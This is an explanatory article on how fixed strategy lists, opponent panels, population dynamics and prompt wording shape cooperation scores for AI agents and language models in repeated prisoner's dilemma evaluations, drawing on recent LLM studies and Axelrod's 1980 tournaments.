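# Cooperation among AI agents in evaluations restricted to a few fixed strategies

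## What is measured when an AI agent is tested against a short list of strategies?

The standard way to test whether an AI agent cooperates is to have it play a small game many times, nearly always the prisoner's dilemma, and count its cooperative moves. The other player is often a fixed rule that fits in one sentence, such as "copy whatever the other player did last", rather than a person or another AI system. Many studies use the same half-dozen rules. Evaluators use them as opponents for the agent, as the options from which a learning agent chooses its own behaviour, and as competitors in simulated populations. A *strategy list* is the limited set of rules that an evaluation allows in any of these roles. Using such a list is convenient, but it determines much of what an evaluation can find.

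### The game

Two players each choose, at the same time and without talking, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores higher by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

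Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, and in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who used it to explain the idea to psychologists. Game theorists write the payoffs as T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0), and any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play they add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet it, since 6 is more than 5. They come from the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025)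 uses the same numbers to test language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

Repetition changes the incentives because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. How much it changes them depends on the *continuation probability* δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. A match lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, or five rounds at δ = 0.8. Against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1−δ) points on average, defecting throughout earns 5 + δ/(1−δ), and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1−δ²). At δ = 0.8 these come to 15, 9 and about 13.9, so cooperation is the best reply. At δ = 0.6 they come to 7.5, 6.5 and about 7.8, so alternating is the best reply. An agent that cooperates in half its rounds may therefore be maximizing its own score.

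If both players know which round is the last and care only about points, the argument for cooperating fails. Defection in the last round can't be punished, so both players defect there. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't win any later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Evaluators deal with this in different ways. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, told the models that there would be ten rounds. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, played thirty rounds but told the model only that there was a good chance of another. Singh and colleagues ran one version with a known length of fifty rounds and another with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each turn. Cooperation figures from these designs are not directly comparable.

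Many simulations also include *noise*, a fixed chance that a player makes the opposite move to the one it intended. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) describes a tournament between strategies written by language models, in which the noise was 10 per cent for each player in some matches.

### The usual strategies

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives a next move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history. The number of such rules grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. Evaluators mostly use a few whose next move depends, at most, on the previous round. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

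| Strategy | Opening | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and the other defected | After it defected and the other cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | D, sometimes C | C | D, sometimes C |
| Grim trigger (without noise) | C | C | D | D | D |
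| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Two of the strategies, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the other player's moves. The remaining four are *conditional strategies*. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that after a defection it still cooperates with some fixed probability. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). A *forgiving strategy* is a conditional strategy that can return to cooperation after the other player has defected. All the conditional strategies in the table except grim trigger are forgiving. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) represents the last four columns as four probabilities of cooperating,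 so tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

Two lists can use the same name for different strategies. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, forgives 10 per cent of defections in Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, but close to half of them in the main simulations of Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*.

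The differences between these rules show up within six rounds. In the lower two rows, the first player intends to cooperate in round 2, but noise turns the move into a defection (in bold).

| Pair | First player | Second player | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and always defect | C D D D D D | D D D D D D | 5 and 10 |
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | C **D** C D C D | C C D C D C | 18 and 13 |
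| Win-stay, lose-shift and win-stay, lose-shift | C **D** D C C C | C C D C C C | 18 and 13 |

Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to always defect, then defects in every later round. Win-stay, lose-shift does much worse against always defect because it cooperates every other round, and it collects 3 points to the defector's 18. Between two tit-for-tat players, one slip starts alternating defections that only another slip can end. After a slip, two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating again by round 4, while two grim trigger players would both be permanently defecting by then.

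### Where a list enters an evaluation

Researchers most often use a list as an *opponent panel*, in which the agent under test plays freely against the rules on the list. Panels range from the four fixed policies of Ye and colleagues to the 240 classical strategies of Singh and colleagues. Their appeal is experimental control. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which uses thirteen such opponents in its cooperation games, explains that every model faces the same opponent behaviour, so the opponent's adaptation cannot confound a comparison between models.

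Das and Dube tested a fairly small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, against a panel of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random play, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In one game against always cooperate, which they print in full, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. Defecting scores the most against a partner that never retaliates. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) formalises the general point that an agent faces an ordinary one-player decision problem while the other players' behaviour is fixed, but not once they learn as well. A panel score therefore partly measures how well the agent works out the best response to a fixed rule.

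An agent can also fail to work out which strategy it is facing. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, Das and Dube's model ended its reasoning with the wrong idea of its opponent. As mutual defections filled the ten rounds of history in its prompt, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always defect and kept defecting, which lowered its own score. Those defections therefore don't show that the model was unwilling to cooperate.

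A list can instead be a menu from which the agent under test must choose its own strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learning agents whose behaviour is determined entirely by p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Always cooperate is (1, 1), always defect is (0, 0), tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q between 0 and 1. (A small error rate, 0.001, keeps p and q just short of exactly 0 or 1.) Each agent repeatedly adjusts p and q slightly in the direction that most raises its own payoff against all the others. The population ended at always defect when all agents learned at the same speed, but approached generous tit-for-tat when the speeds varied.

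Wolfe and Plotkin's menu includes neither win-stay, lose-shift nor grim trigger, since both depend on the player's own last move as well as the other's. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) lets two learners choose among all deterministic rules that look back one round. There, the forgiving rule win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium for both learners, as can grim trigger and always defect. Generous tit-for-tat, the forgiving rule that Wolfe and Plotkin's learners reach, is unavailable because it needs a random element. Each menu therefore rules out the other study's forgiving rule before any learning starts.

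The third role is the *population*, in which the strategies on the list compete and those with higher payoffs become more common. Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models from OpenAI and Google into such a population alongside ten classical strategies, starting with two copies of each. A model has to do well against whatever mix of strategies survives, and its own play helps determine that mix.

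### Three things called cooperation

The *cooperation rate* is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative, over stated opponents and rounds. Ye and colleagues compute it as the number of rounds in which the agent cooperated divided by ten. If their software could not read a model's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection, so garbled output lowers the rate. The rate also depends on the opponents. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models that are now old play hundred-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability, which they varied from 0 to 1. The result for each model was a curve. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, for example, were especially forgiving while the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Averaging such a curve into one number requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of opponent.

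The *joint payoff* of a pair is the sum of what the two players earn. It often, but not always, rises and falls with the cooperation rate. The two pairs with a slip in the table above both earn 31 points together over six rounds, yet the tit-for-tat players cooperate in 7 of their 12 moves and the win-stay, lose-shift players in 9 of 12. This happens because one-sided exploitation lowers the joint payoff only slightly, yielding 5 points a round, against 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. The mismatch is starker in the game that Das and Dube print, where the model cooperates in 7 of 30 rounds, or 23 per cent. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pair would still earn 157 of a possible 180 points. That total alone would suggest that the two players were getting on rather well, although 136 of the points would go to the model.

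The third quantity is the *share of cooperators* in a population once it settles, which describes the outcome of competition between strategies rather than the behavior of any single agent. To measure it, researchers must decide which strategies count as cooperators. In a population without defectors or noise, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate make the same moves, so a count of unconditional cooperators could be zero even though every move is cooperative.

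*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) shows how much an agent's own behaviour can differ from a population's outcome. The study multiplied the payoffs by ten different factors and classified the play of five language models as always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. It then compared the result with a simulated population of the same four rules. As the stakes rose, defection became more common in the simulation, while the language models, taken together, became more cooperative. The study presents this difference as only descriptive. The simulation selects among rules, whereas the models were fixed agents under no selection, so neither result refutes the other.

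### How strategies spread in a population

In these simulations, a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. This idea predates the use of game theory in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes how R. A. Fisher used it to explain equal numbers of males and females. When one sex is scarce, its members have more grandchildren on average, so the scarcity corrects itself.

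*Replicator dynamics* treats the population as very large and tracks only the share of each strategy. Take half tit-for-tat and half always defect, with a continuation probability of 0.8. Two tit-for-tat players earn 15 points each per match and two defectors earn 5 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat earns 4 and the defector 9. Averaged over the mix, tit-for-tat earns 9.5, always defect 7, and the population as a whole 8.25. Now multiply each strategy's share by its own average and divide by the population's average:

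new share = old share × (strategy's average payoff ÷ population's average payoff)

Tit-for-tat rises from 50 per cent of the population to about 58 per cent, and the procedure repeats with the new shares. The procedure involves no chance, so with these payoffs tit-for-tat takes over if it starts above one seventh of the population and dies out if it starts below.

The *Moran process* works with a fixed, finite number of individuals. Each step copies one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an individual chosen uniformly at random. Eventually one strategy takes over the whole population. At the same payoffs as before, a single tit-for-tat player among nine defectors earns 4 points per match, while the defectors average about 5.4. Its chance of being copied in the first step is therefore 7.5 per cent, below the 10 per cent it would have if payoffs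 made no difference. It may still multiply, and once there are three or more tit-for-tat players, they earn more than the defectors. Over the whole process, tit-for-tat has a 10.1 per cent chance of taking over, whereas under replicator dynamics it has no chance from the same one-in-ten start.

Studies use different rules for how strategies spread. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, they spread by imitation rather than through births and deaths. An individual compares its payoff with that of a random role model and is more likely to adopt the role model's strategy the better the role model has done. Payne and Alloui-Cros use a rule close to replicator dynamics, but they multiply the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average, in a population of only 24. If the average score is 2.5 points per move,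 two copies of a strategy that scores 3 become 2 × (3/2.5)² = 2.88, which rounds to three. Two copies of a strategy that scores 1.2 become 0.46, which rounds to zero, so one bad phase can remove a strategy permanently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies replicator dynamics to six language models, treating each whole AI system as a strategy.

### What overstating and understating mean

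An evaluation can overstate or understate cooperation only relative to a target. The sensible target is how much the same agents would cooperate when deployed, with the partners and options they encounter there.

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat, and an evaluator tests it against two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, for six rounds each without noise. The agent cooperates in all six rounds with the cooperator and in one of six with the defector, so its average cooperation rate is 58 per cent. The same agent's cooperation rate in use depends on its partners. If they are all copies of itself, the rate is 100 per cent, and the test result is 42 points too low. If nine in ten always defect and the tenth always cooperates, the rate is 25 per cent, and the test result is 33 points too high.

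Results from a test with a fixed menu of strategies apply to a real setting only if agents there have the same options. Agents that can respond to a long history or switch rules partway through may settle on behaviour that isn't on the menu. Results from a population model also require the same starting mix of strategies and some reason to think that selection happens at all. For example, a company that deploys one model to a million customers is not running a Moran process, in which strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread.

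The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that the error in panel scores varies, which would make it hard for evaluators to correct. The researchers wrote the same persona, a payoff-maximising player looking for patterns to exploit, once as prose and once as a bulleted list. In *self-play*, where a model plays a copy of itself, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2 per cent with prose to 23.0 per cent with the list. Against the four fixed opponents, the change in format shifted its rate by only 27 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reacted more strongly in self-play, but DeepSeek-v3.2 reacted somewhat more strongly against the fixed opponents. No single correction would have let an evaluator recover the self-play figures from the panel figures. Self-play is the right target only for agents whose partners in use are their own copies.

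## How does the choice of opponents change an agent's cooperation score?

In ten-round matches without noise, an agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates and in one round against an opponent that always defects. A panel of those two opponents therefore gives it a cooperation rate of 55 per cent. If the evaluator adds tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat to the panel, the agent cooperates in every round with both, and its rate rises to 77.5 per cent. In self-play the rate is 100 per cent. The agent follows the same rule in all three tests. Its cooperation rate depends on the panel as well as the rule, so the rate is hard to interpret if the panel isn't stated.

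The table gives the same three figures for some other rules. Suspicious tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, like tit-for-tat, but defects in the first round. Generous tit-for-tat here forgives 10 per cent of defections.

| Agent's rule | Against always cooperate and always defect | With tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat added | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
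| Win-stay, lose-shift | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 55% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 55% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 45% | about 50% | 0% |

Win-stay, lose-shift scores higher than tit-for-tat on both panels, but only because it cooperates with always defect every other round and is exploited each time.

The gap between two agents' scores on a panel can grow or vanish when each agent plays its own copy. Suspicious tit-for-tat trails tit-for-tat by 10 points on the smaller panel but by 100 points in self-play, where two copies both defect first and then copy each other's defection for the whole match. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat are 45 points apart on the smaller panel but score the same in self-play, because two copies of tit-for-tat never defect against each other.

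For agents that respond only to the other player's last move, a short formula describes the dependence. Let p and q again be the agent's chances of cooperating after the other player's cooperation and defection, and let w be the share of rounds in which the opponent has just cooperated. Then:

cooperation rate after the first round = w × p + (1 − w) × q

The panel of opponents affects an agent's cooperation rate through w. For tit-for-tat, p is 1 and q is 0, so its cooperation rate after the first move equals w. The agent also affects w if its opponents respond to its moves, since an agent that defects against tit-for-tat will meet more defection.

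### Strategies that a panel cannot tell apart

If no opponent on a panel ever defects first, always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all cooperate in every round and score 100 per cent. They get the same score even though always cooperate would let any partner exploit it indefinitely and grim trigger would never cooperate again after one accidental defection by its partner. Adding always defect to the panel still doesn't separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because against it both cooperate once and then defect nine times.

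An opponent that defects and then goes back to cooperating does separate them. The table shows how many times each rule cooperates in ten rounds against suspicious tit-for-tat and against two scripted opponents that defect only in the stated rounds, whatever the agent does.

| Agent's rule | Opponent defects in round 3 | Opponent defects in rounds 3 and 6 | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
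| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If its opponent defects only in round 3, tit-for-tat defects once, in round 4, and then resumes cooperating. Grim trigger defects in all seven remaining rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift also defects in all seven, because it repeats moves that score well and its defection in round 4 earns 5 points from a cooperating opponent. It switches back to cooperating only if the opponent defects again, which cuts that payoff to 1.

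Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, matched GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with an opponent that defected once and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. They reasonably described the model as unforgiving, though a player using win-stay, lose-shift would have made the same moves. Self-play would not have revealed this behaviour unless one of the copies had defected first. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

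Fontana and colleagues used opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability, a panel that separates all four rules. Over a hundred rounds against an opponent that cooperates 70 per cent of the time, always cooperate cooperates in 100 per cent of rounds, tit-for-tat in about 70, win-stay lose-shift in about 50 and grim trigger in about 3. One of their three models, Llama 3, cooperated little unless the opponent always cooperated, roughly as grim trigger would. The weakness of the design is that a random opponent never responds to the agent, so constant defection is the best reply at every setting. Since the models didn't play each other either, the results don't show whether a model could build up cooperation with a partner that reciprocates.

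These older studies both provide little evidence about how much wording matters compared with the choice of opponents. The position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither systematically varied the persona, the game description and the presentation of past rounds together.

Ye and colleagues use four opponents in their experiments: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect, and one that cooperates or defects at random with equal odds. Against this panel, tit-for-tat would score about 66 per cent on average and grim trigger about 58. The whole difference comes from the random opponent, so an evaluator who removed it because deployed agents don't face random opponents could no longer use the panel to tell the two rules apart.

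### Fixed opponents, copies and other models in 51,906 trials

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has the largest data set on these questions, covering 25 models and 38 games. Its cooperation rates combine results from ten of those games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six others, including public-goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. In most of the ten games, the model was told there would be ten rounds.

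Sixteen models, most of them small, played each other, their own copies and the fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. A second group of nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The study's headline result is a 48-fold range in cooperation, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, in the first group, to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, in the second. The two ends of the range therefore come from models that faced different sets of opponents.

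The study also reports each model's p and q, which can be used to estimate how much this matters. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.1 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 1.0 per cent after a defection. If it responded the same way to other opponents, no panel could lift its rate much above 2 per cent, so the bottom of the range would barely move. The top could move much more. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection. In 72 per cent of its rounds after the first, its opponent had cooperated in the previous round, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. With w at 31 per cent, the formula gives Claude Opus 4.6 a cooperation rate of about 32 per cent after the first round, instead of 68.

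This comparison is rough because GPT-5 Nano partly caused its opponents' defections. Even in a fixed panel, tit-for-tat would defect against it more often than against Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the difference comes from how the two models play. The rest comes from the uneven line-up of opponents, and it's impossible to tell from the pooled figures how large each part is.

The same problem affects a comparison within one company. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the first group, scored 39.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the second, scored 70.9. The study treats such gaps between Anthropic's small and large models as consistent with cooperation rising with capability. But Haiku's opponents had just cooperated in 50 per cent of the relevant rounds, and Sonnet's in 73 per cent. Giving Haiku Sonnet's w but keeping its own p and q shrinks the gap in rounds after the first from 31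 points to 17. Nearly half of the apparent effect of model size is therefore associated with how often the opponents cooperated.

A change of panel can also reverse a ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, faced the same kinds of opponent and scored 39.8 and 37.5 per cent. Their responses were quite different:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
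|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% |

If these percentages stayed the same on other panels, Haiku would rank as more cooperative than Ministral after the first round whenever w exceeded about 48 per cent, and Ministral would rank higher whenever w fell below that. An evaluator who picked mostly reciprocating opponents and one who picked mostly defectors would therefore publish opposite rankings. Reporting p and q separately avoids this, but the result is harder to quote.

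Those two numbers still don't distinguish some strategies. The study calls a model a "grudge-holder" if it cooperates in more than 60 per cent of rounds after cooperation and less than 3 per cent after defection, and likens this pattern to grim trigger. Gemini 3 Flash, at 83.6 and 0.3 per cent, is one example. GPT-4.1, at 72.2 and 1.5 per cent, also meets these thresholds, but the study's table lists it with the "strict reciprocators". Tit-for-tat also never cooperates straight after a defection, but unlike grim trigger, it resumes cooperating once the opponent does. An average over all rounds that follow cooperation doesn't isolate the rounds where the two rules differ. The study's thirteen fixed opponents for cooperation games include suspicious tit-for-tat, which would separate the rules if the results were broken down by opponent and round.

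The study tested the sixteen smaller models in both self-play and *cross-play*, in which an agent meets a different agent. Most of them cooperated with their own copies at least about as much as they did, on average, with the other fifteen, so their self-play rates were approximate upper bounds on their cross-play rates. Reciprocating agents would be expected to show this pattern, because playing against its own copy does not lower such an agent's cooperation rate, while playing against partners such as GPT-5 Nano does.

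It is harder to tell whether the models' behaviour towards the fixed opponents would have predicted their behaviour towards each other. The main cooperation rates for the sixteen models combine all their opponents into one number. The nine larger models played only against simple fixed strategies, so their results don't show how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for example, would treat each other.

The larger models' rates are also less precise. Claude Opus 4.6's rate comes from 72 trials and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 79 per cent, while GPT-5 Nano's rate comes from 378 trials.

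The study can't compare the effect of opponents with that of wording. It replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters that changed from trial to trial, so a model's reaction to those words couldn't affect the results. Prompts that varied the cover story, the stated goal and the personality were also planned, but weren't run at scale.

### Five opponents over thirty rounds

Chaipat Tirapongprasert, the lead author of the study with Das and Dube, ran fifty games against each of the five fixed strategies and reports the results separately, which shows how one model can look different against different opponents. After the model finished reasoning in each round, Tirapongprasert made it choose between the two moves and recorded the probability it gave to each. The figures below are averages of those probabilities, so they only approximate the share of moves that were cooperative. Grim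 trigger is missing because its published average mixes rounds in which cooperation is the best reply with rounds in which defection is.

| Opponent | Best reply | Model's average probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 17% |
| Random play | Defect | 13% |
| Always defect | Defect | 6% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 35% |

Always cooperate was the opponent that raised the score of the tit-for-tat agent at the start of this section, but it lowers this model's score. The model would score about 35 per cent on a panel of tit-for-tat alone, and adding always cooperate would bring its average down to 26. A panel full of cooperative opponents raises the score of an agent that reciprocates and lowers the score of one that exploits, so an evaluator can't correct for such a panel by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

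The length of the match also affects the score, because the model needed time to learn that it could defect without being punished. Against always cooperate, its average probability of cooperating was 40 per cent in the first ten rounds, 8 per cent in the next ten and 2 per cent in the last ten. With this opponent, the cooperation score would have been more than twice as high in a ten-round evaluation as in the thirty-round one.

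Besides tit-for-tat, the model failed to recognise grim trigger, which it named correctly in only about a fifth of rounds. Grim trigger behaves exactly like always cooperate until somebody defects. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt looked the same whether the opponent was playing grim trigger, tit-for-tat or always defect.

Under the stated rules, the model had a reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, though cooperating throughout was only slightly better than alternating between defection and cooperation. The prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round. At that probability, cooperating throughout earns 10 points on average, alternating earns 9.8, and constant defection earns 7.3.

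Tirapongprasert's experiment shows that the opponent matters a great deal for the one model tested, which has 14 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Because the experiment used only one prompt and no matches between models, it doesn't show how the model would treat a copy of itself, or whether rewording the prompt would have changed the scores as much as changing the opponent did.

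### Changing the prompt and the opponent together

Ye and colleagues most directly compare the effect of opponents with the effect of wording, using thirty matches per condition. Their position paper uses the same simulation settings, so it adds detail but isn't an independent replication. Besides the prose and bulleted-list versions of the payoff-maximising persona, they tried one that presented the same content in a small table.

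Some of GPT-5.2's cooperation rates can be calculated from its payoffs. Against always cooperate, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. In the position paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table version than with the prose version, the largest possible difference, and 1.46 more than with the bulleted list. It must therefore have defected in every round with the table version, in none with the prose version, and in about 27 per cent with the bulleted list. The self-play column comes from the later audit.

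| Format of GPT-5.2's persona | Cooperation with always cooperate | Cooperation with its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% |
| Bulleted list | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

The last two rows swap order between the columns. The table version was the least cooperative of the three against all four fixed opponents, but it cooperated almost fully with its own copy. Switching from prose to the table changed GPT-5.2's rate by an average of 59 points against the fixed opponents and by only about 1 point in self-play. An evaluator who tested the format change only in self-play would have missed its large effect on cooperation with the fixed opponents.

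The two settings may have differed in more than the opponent. An agent makes its first move before it has seen any of the other player's moves. According to the payoffs, the table version defected on the first move of every match against always cooperate. If it had also done so against its copy, its self-play rate could not have exceeded 90 per cent. So, provided that the runs in the two papers are comparable, something in the prompt probably differed too. One possibility is the name given to the other player. In the memory experiments, the history shown to the model refers to an "opponent" in the fixed-opponent matches and to the "other agent" in the two-model matches. Part of the panel's apparent effect could therefore be due to wording.

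Ye and colleagues repeated the exercise with three versions of the game's description and four ways of presenting past rounds. One description used the standard terms, one used moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit"), and one used the language of risk. The next table shows the largest shift in self-play cooperation, in percentage points, from each kind of change. Asterisks mark shifts that could be due to chance.

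| What changed in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Description of the game | 19 | 3 | 9* | 9 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6 | 3* | 14* | 1* |

Counting all pairs of versions, there are twelve comparisons for each of the four models, or 48 in total. In 24 of them, the effect in self-play was statistically indistinguishable from the average effect against the fixed opponents. It was smaller in 15, ten of them involving Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger in nine. With this many comparisons, a few of the differences will be due to chance, and Ye and colleagues did not adjust their confidence intervals for that. But the largest differences are well beyond chance, and they go in both directions.

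The choice of fixed opponents probably explains some of the cases in which self-play looked more sensitive. The fixed-opponent figure averages the size of the effect over four opponents, including always defect. An agent trying to maximise its payoff will soon defect against that opponent whatever the format of its persona, which lowers the average. A panel of tit-for-tat and always cooperate might have appeared considerably more sensitive to the same changes in wording.

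Other details of the set-up also seem to matter. The moralised description raised GPT-5.2's self-play rate by 19 points over the standard one, so the rate with the standard description was at most 81 per cent. Both versions used the prose persona, with which the model had scored 98 per cent in the same study's persona experiment. Its results with the same persona therefore differed by at least 17 points between the two experiments.

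For GPT-5.2, the persona's format can change the score about as much as the choice of opponent. Changing the opponent from always cooperate to a copy of the model moved the table version's cooperation rate by 97 points, and changing the persona from prose to a bulleted list moved the self-play rate by 75. How the prompt presented past rounds mattered far less. In self-play, the prompt changes hardly affected DeepSeek-v3.2, and none of them shifted its average against the fixed opponents by much more than 10 points, so testing that model alone would not have revealed the problem.

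## How far do tournament results depend on who enters?

In a round-robin tournament every entry plays every other entry, so changing the *field*, the full set of entrants, can change who wins. Two tournaments from around 1980, which made tit-for-tat famous, show this especially well because enough of their data survives to recalculate the scores with some entries removed and others added.

### Fourteen experts and two kingmakers

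To learn how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked people to send in computer programs that would play it. He recruited fourteen entrants, mainly experts in game theory, for the tournament reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average points per match. With the usual payoffs, two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

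Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points. Like tit-for-tat, the next seven programs never defected first, except in some cases in the last few rounds. Axelrod called such programs "nice". The eight nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

Since the nice programs all earned about 600 points from each other, their order depended on how they did against the rest. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, found that two low-ranked programs, which he called kingmakers, largely determined that order. The more important one, Downing, estimated how the other player responded to its moves and then chose whatever would score best in the long run. Its initial estimate was that the other player wouldn't respond at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. After tit-for-tat's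 replies, it estimated that cooperating would score better, and tit-for-tat earned 597 points from the match. Grim trigger responded to the first defection by defecting for the rest of its match with Downing, and earned 207.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full table of scores. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) The table makes a simple test possible. Removing a program from the tournament only means deleting its row and column, because the other matches would have gone the same way without it. These are the recalculated results:

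| Program removed | Winner | Winner's average | Tit-for-tat's average | Tit-for-tat's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tit-for-tat | 504 | 504 | 1st |
| Graaskamp (9th) | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 514 | 498 | 2nd |
| Downing (10th) | Nydegger | 509 | 498 | 2nd |
| Both | Nydegger | 515 | 490 | 8th |

Tit-for-tat's win depended on the two kingmakers, which finished in the middle of the table. If either one had been missing, tit-for-tat would have lost, and if both had been missing, it would have come last among the nice programs. Removing any one of the other twelve programs leaves it in first place.

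The result also depended on which programs nobody entered. Axelrod found at least three that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was *tit-for-two-tats*, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to prospective contestants as a sample to show them the format. Another was a version of Downing with a more optimistic opening assumption. Axelrod concluded that even experts had underrated forgiveness.

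### The same advice in a second field

For the second tournament, Axelrod advertised in magazines for users of small computers and invited back the entrants from the first. He received 62 entries from six countries. Axelrod (1980) stresses in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the entrants could draw on the lessons of the first tournament. He also removed the fixed final round. The rules stated that a match had a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after each move, but in practice he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.

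Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, nobody else did, and it won again. Tit-for-two-tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith entered, came 24th.

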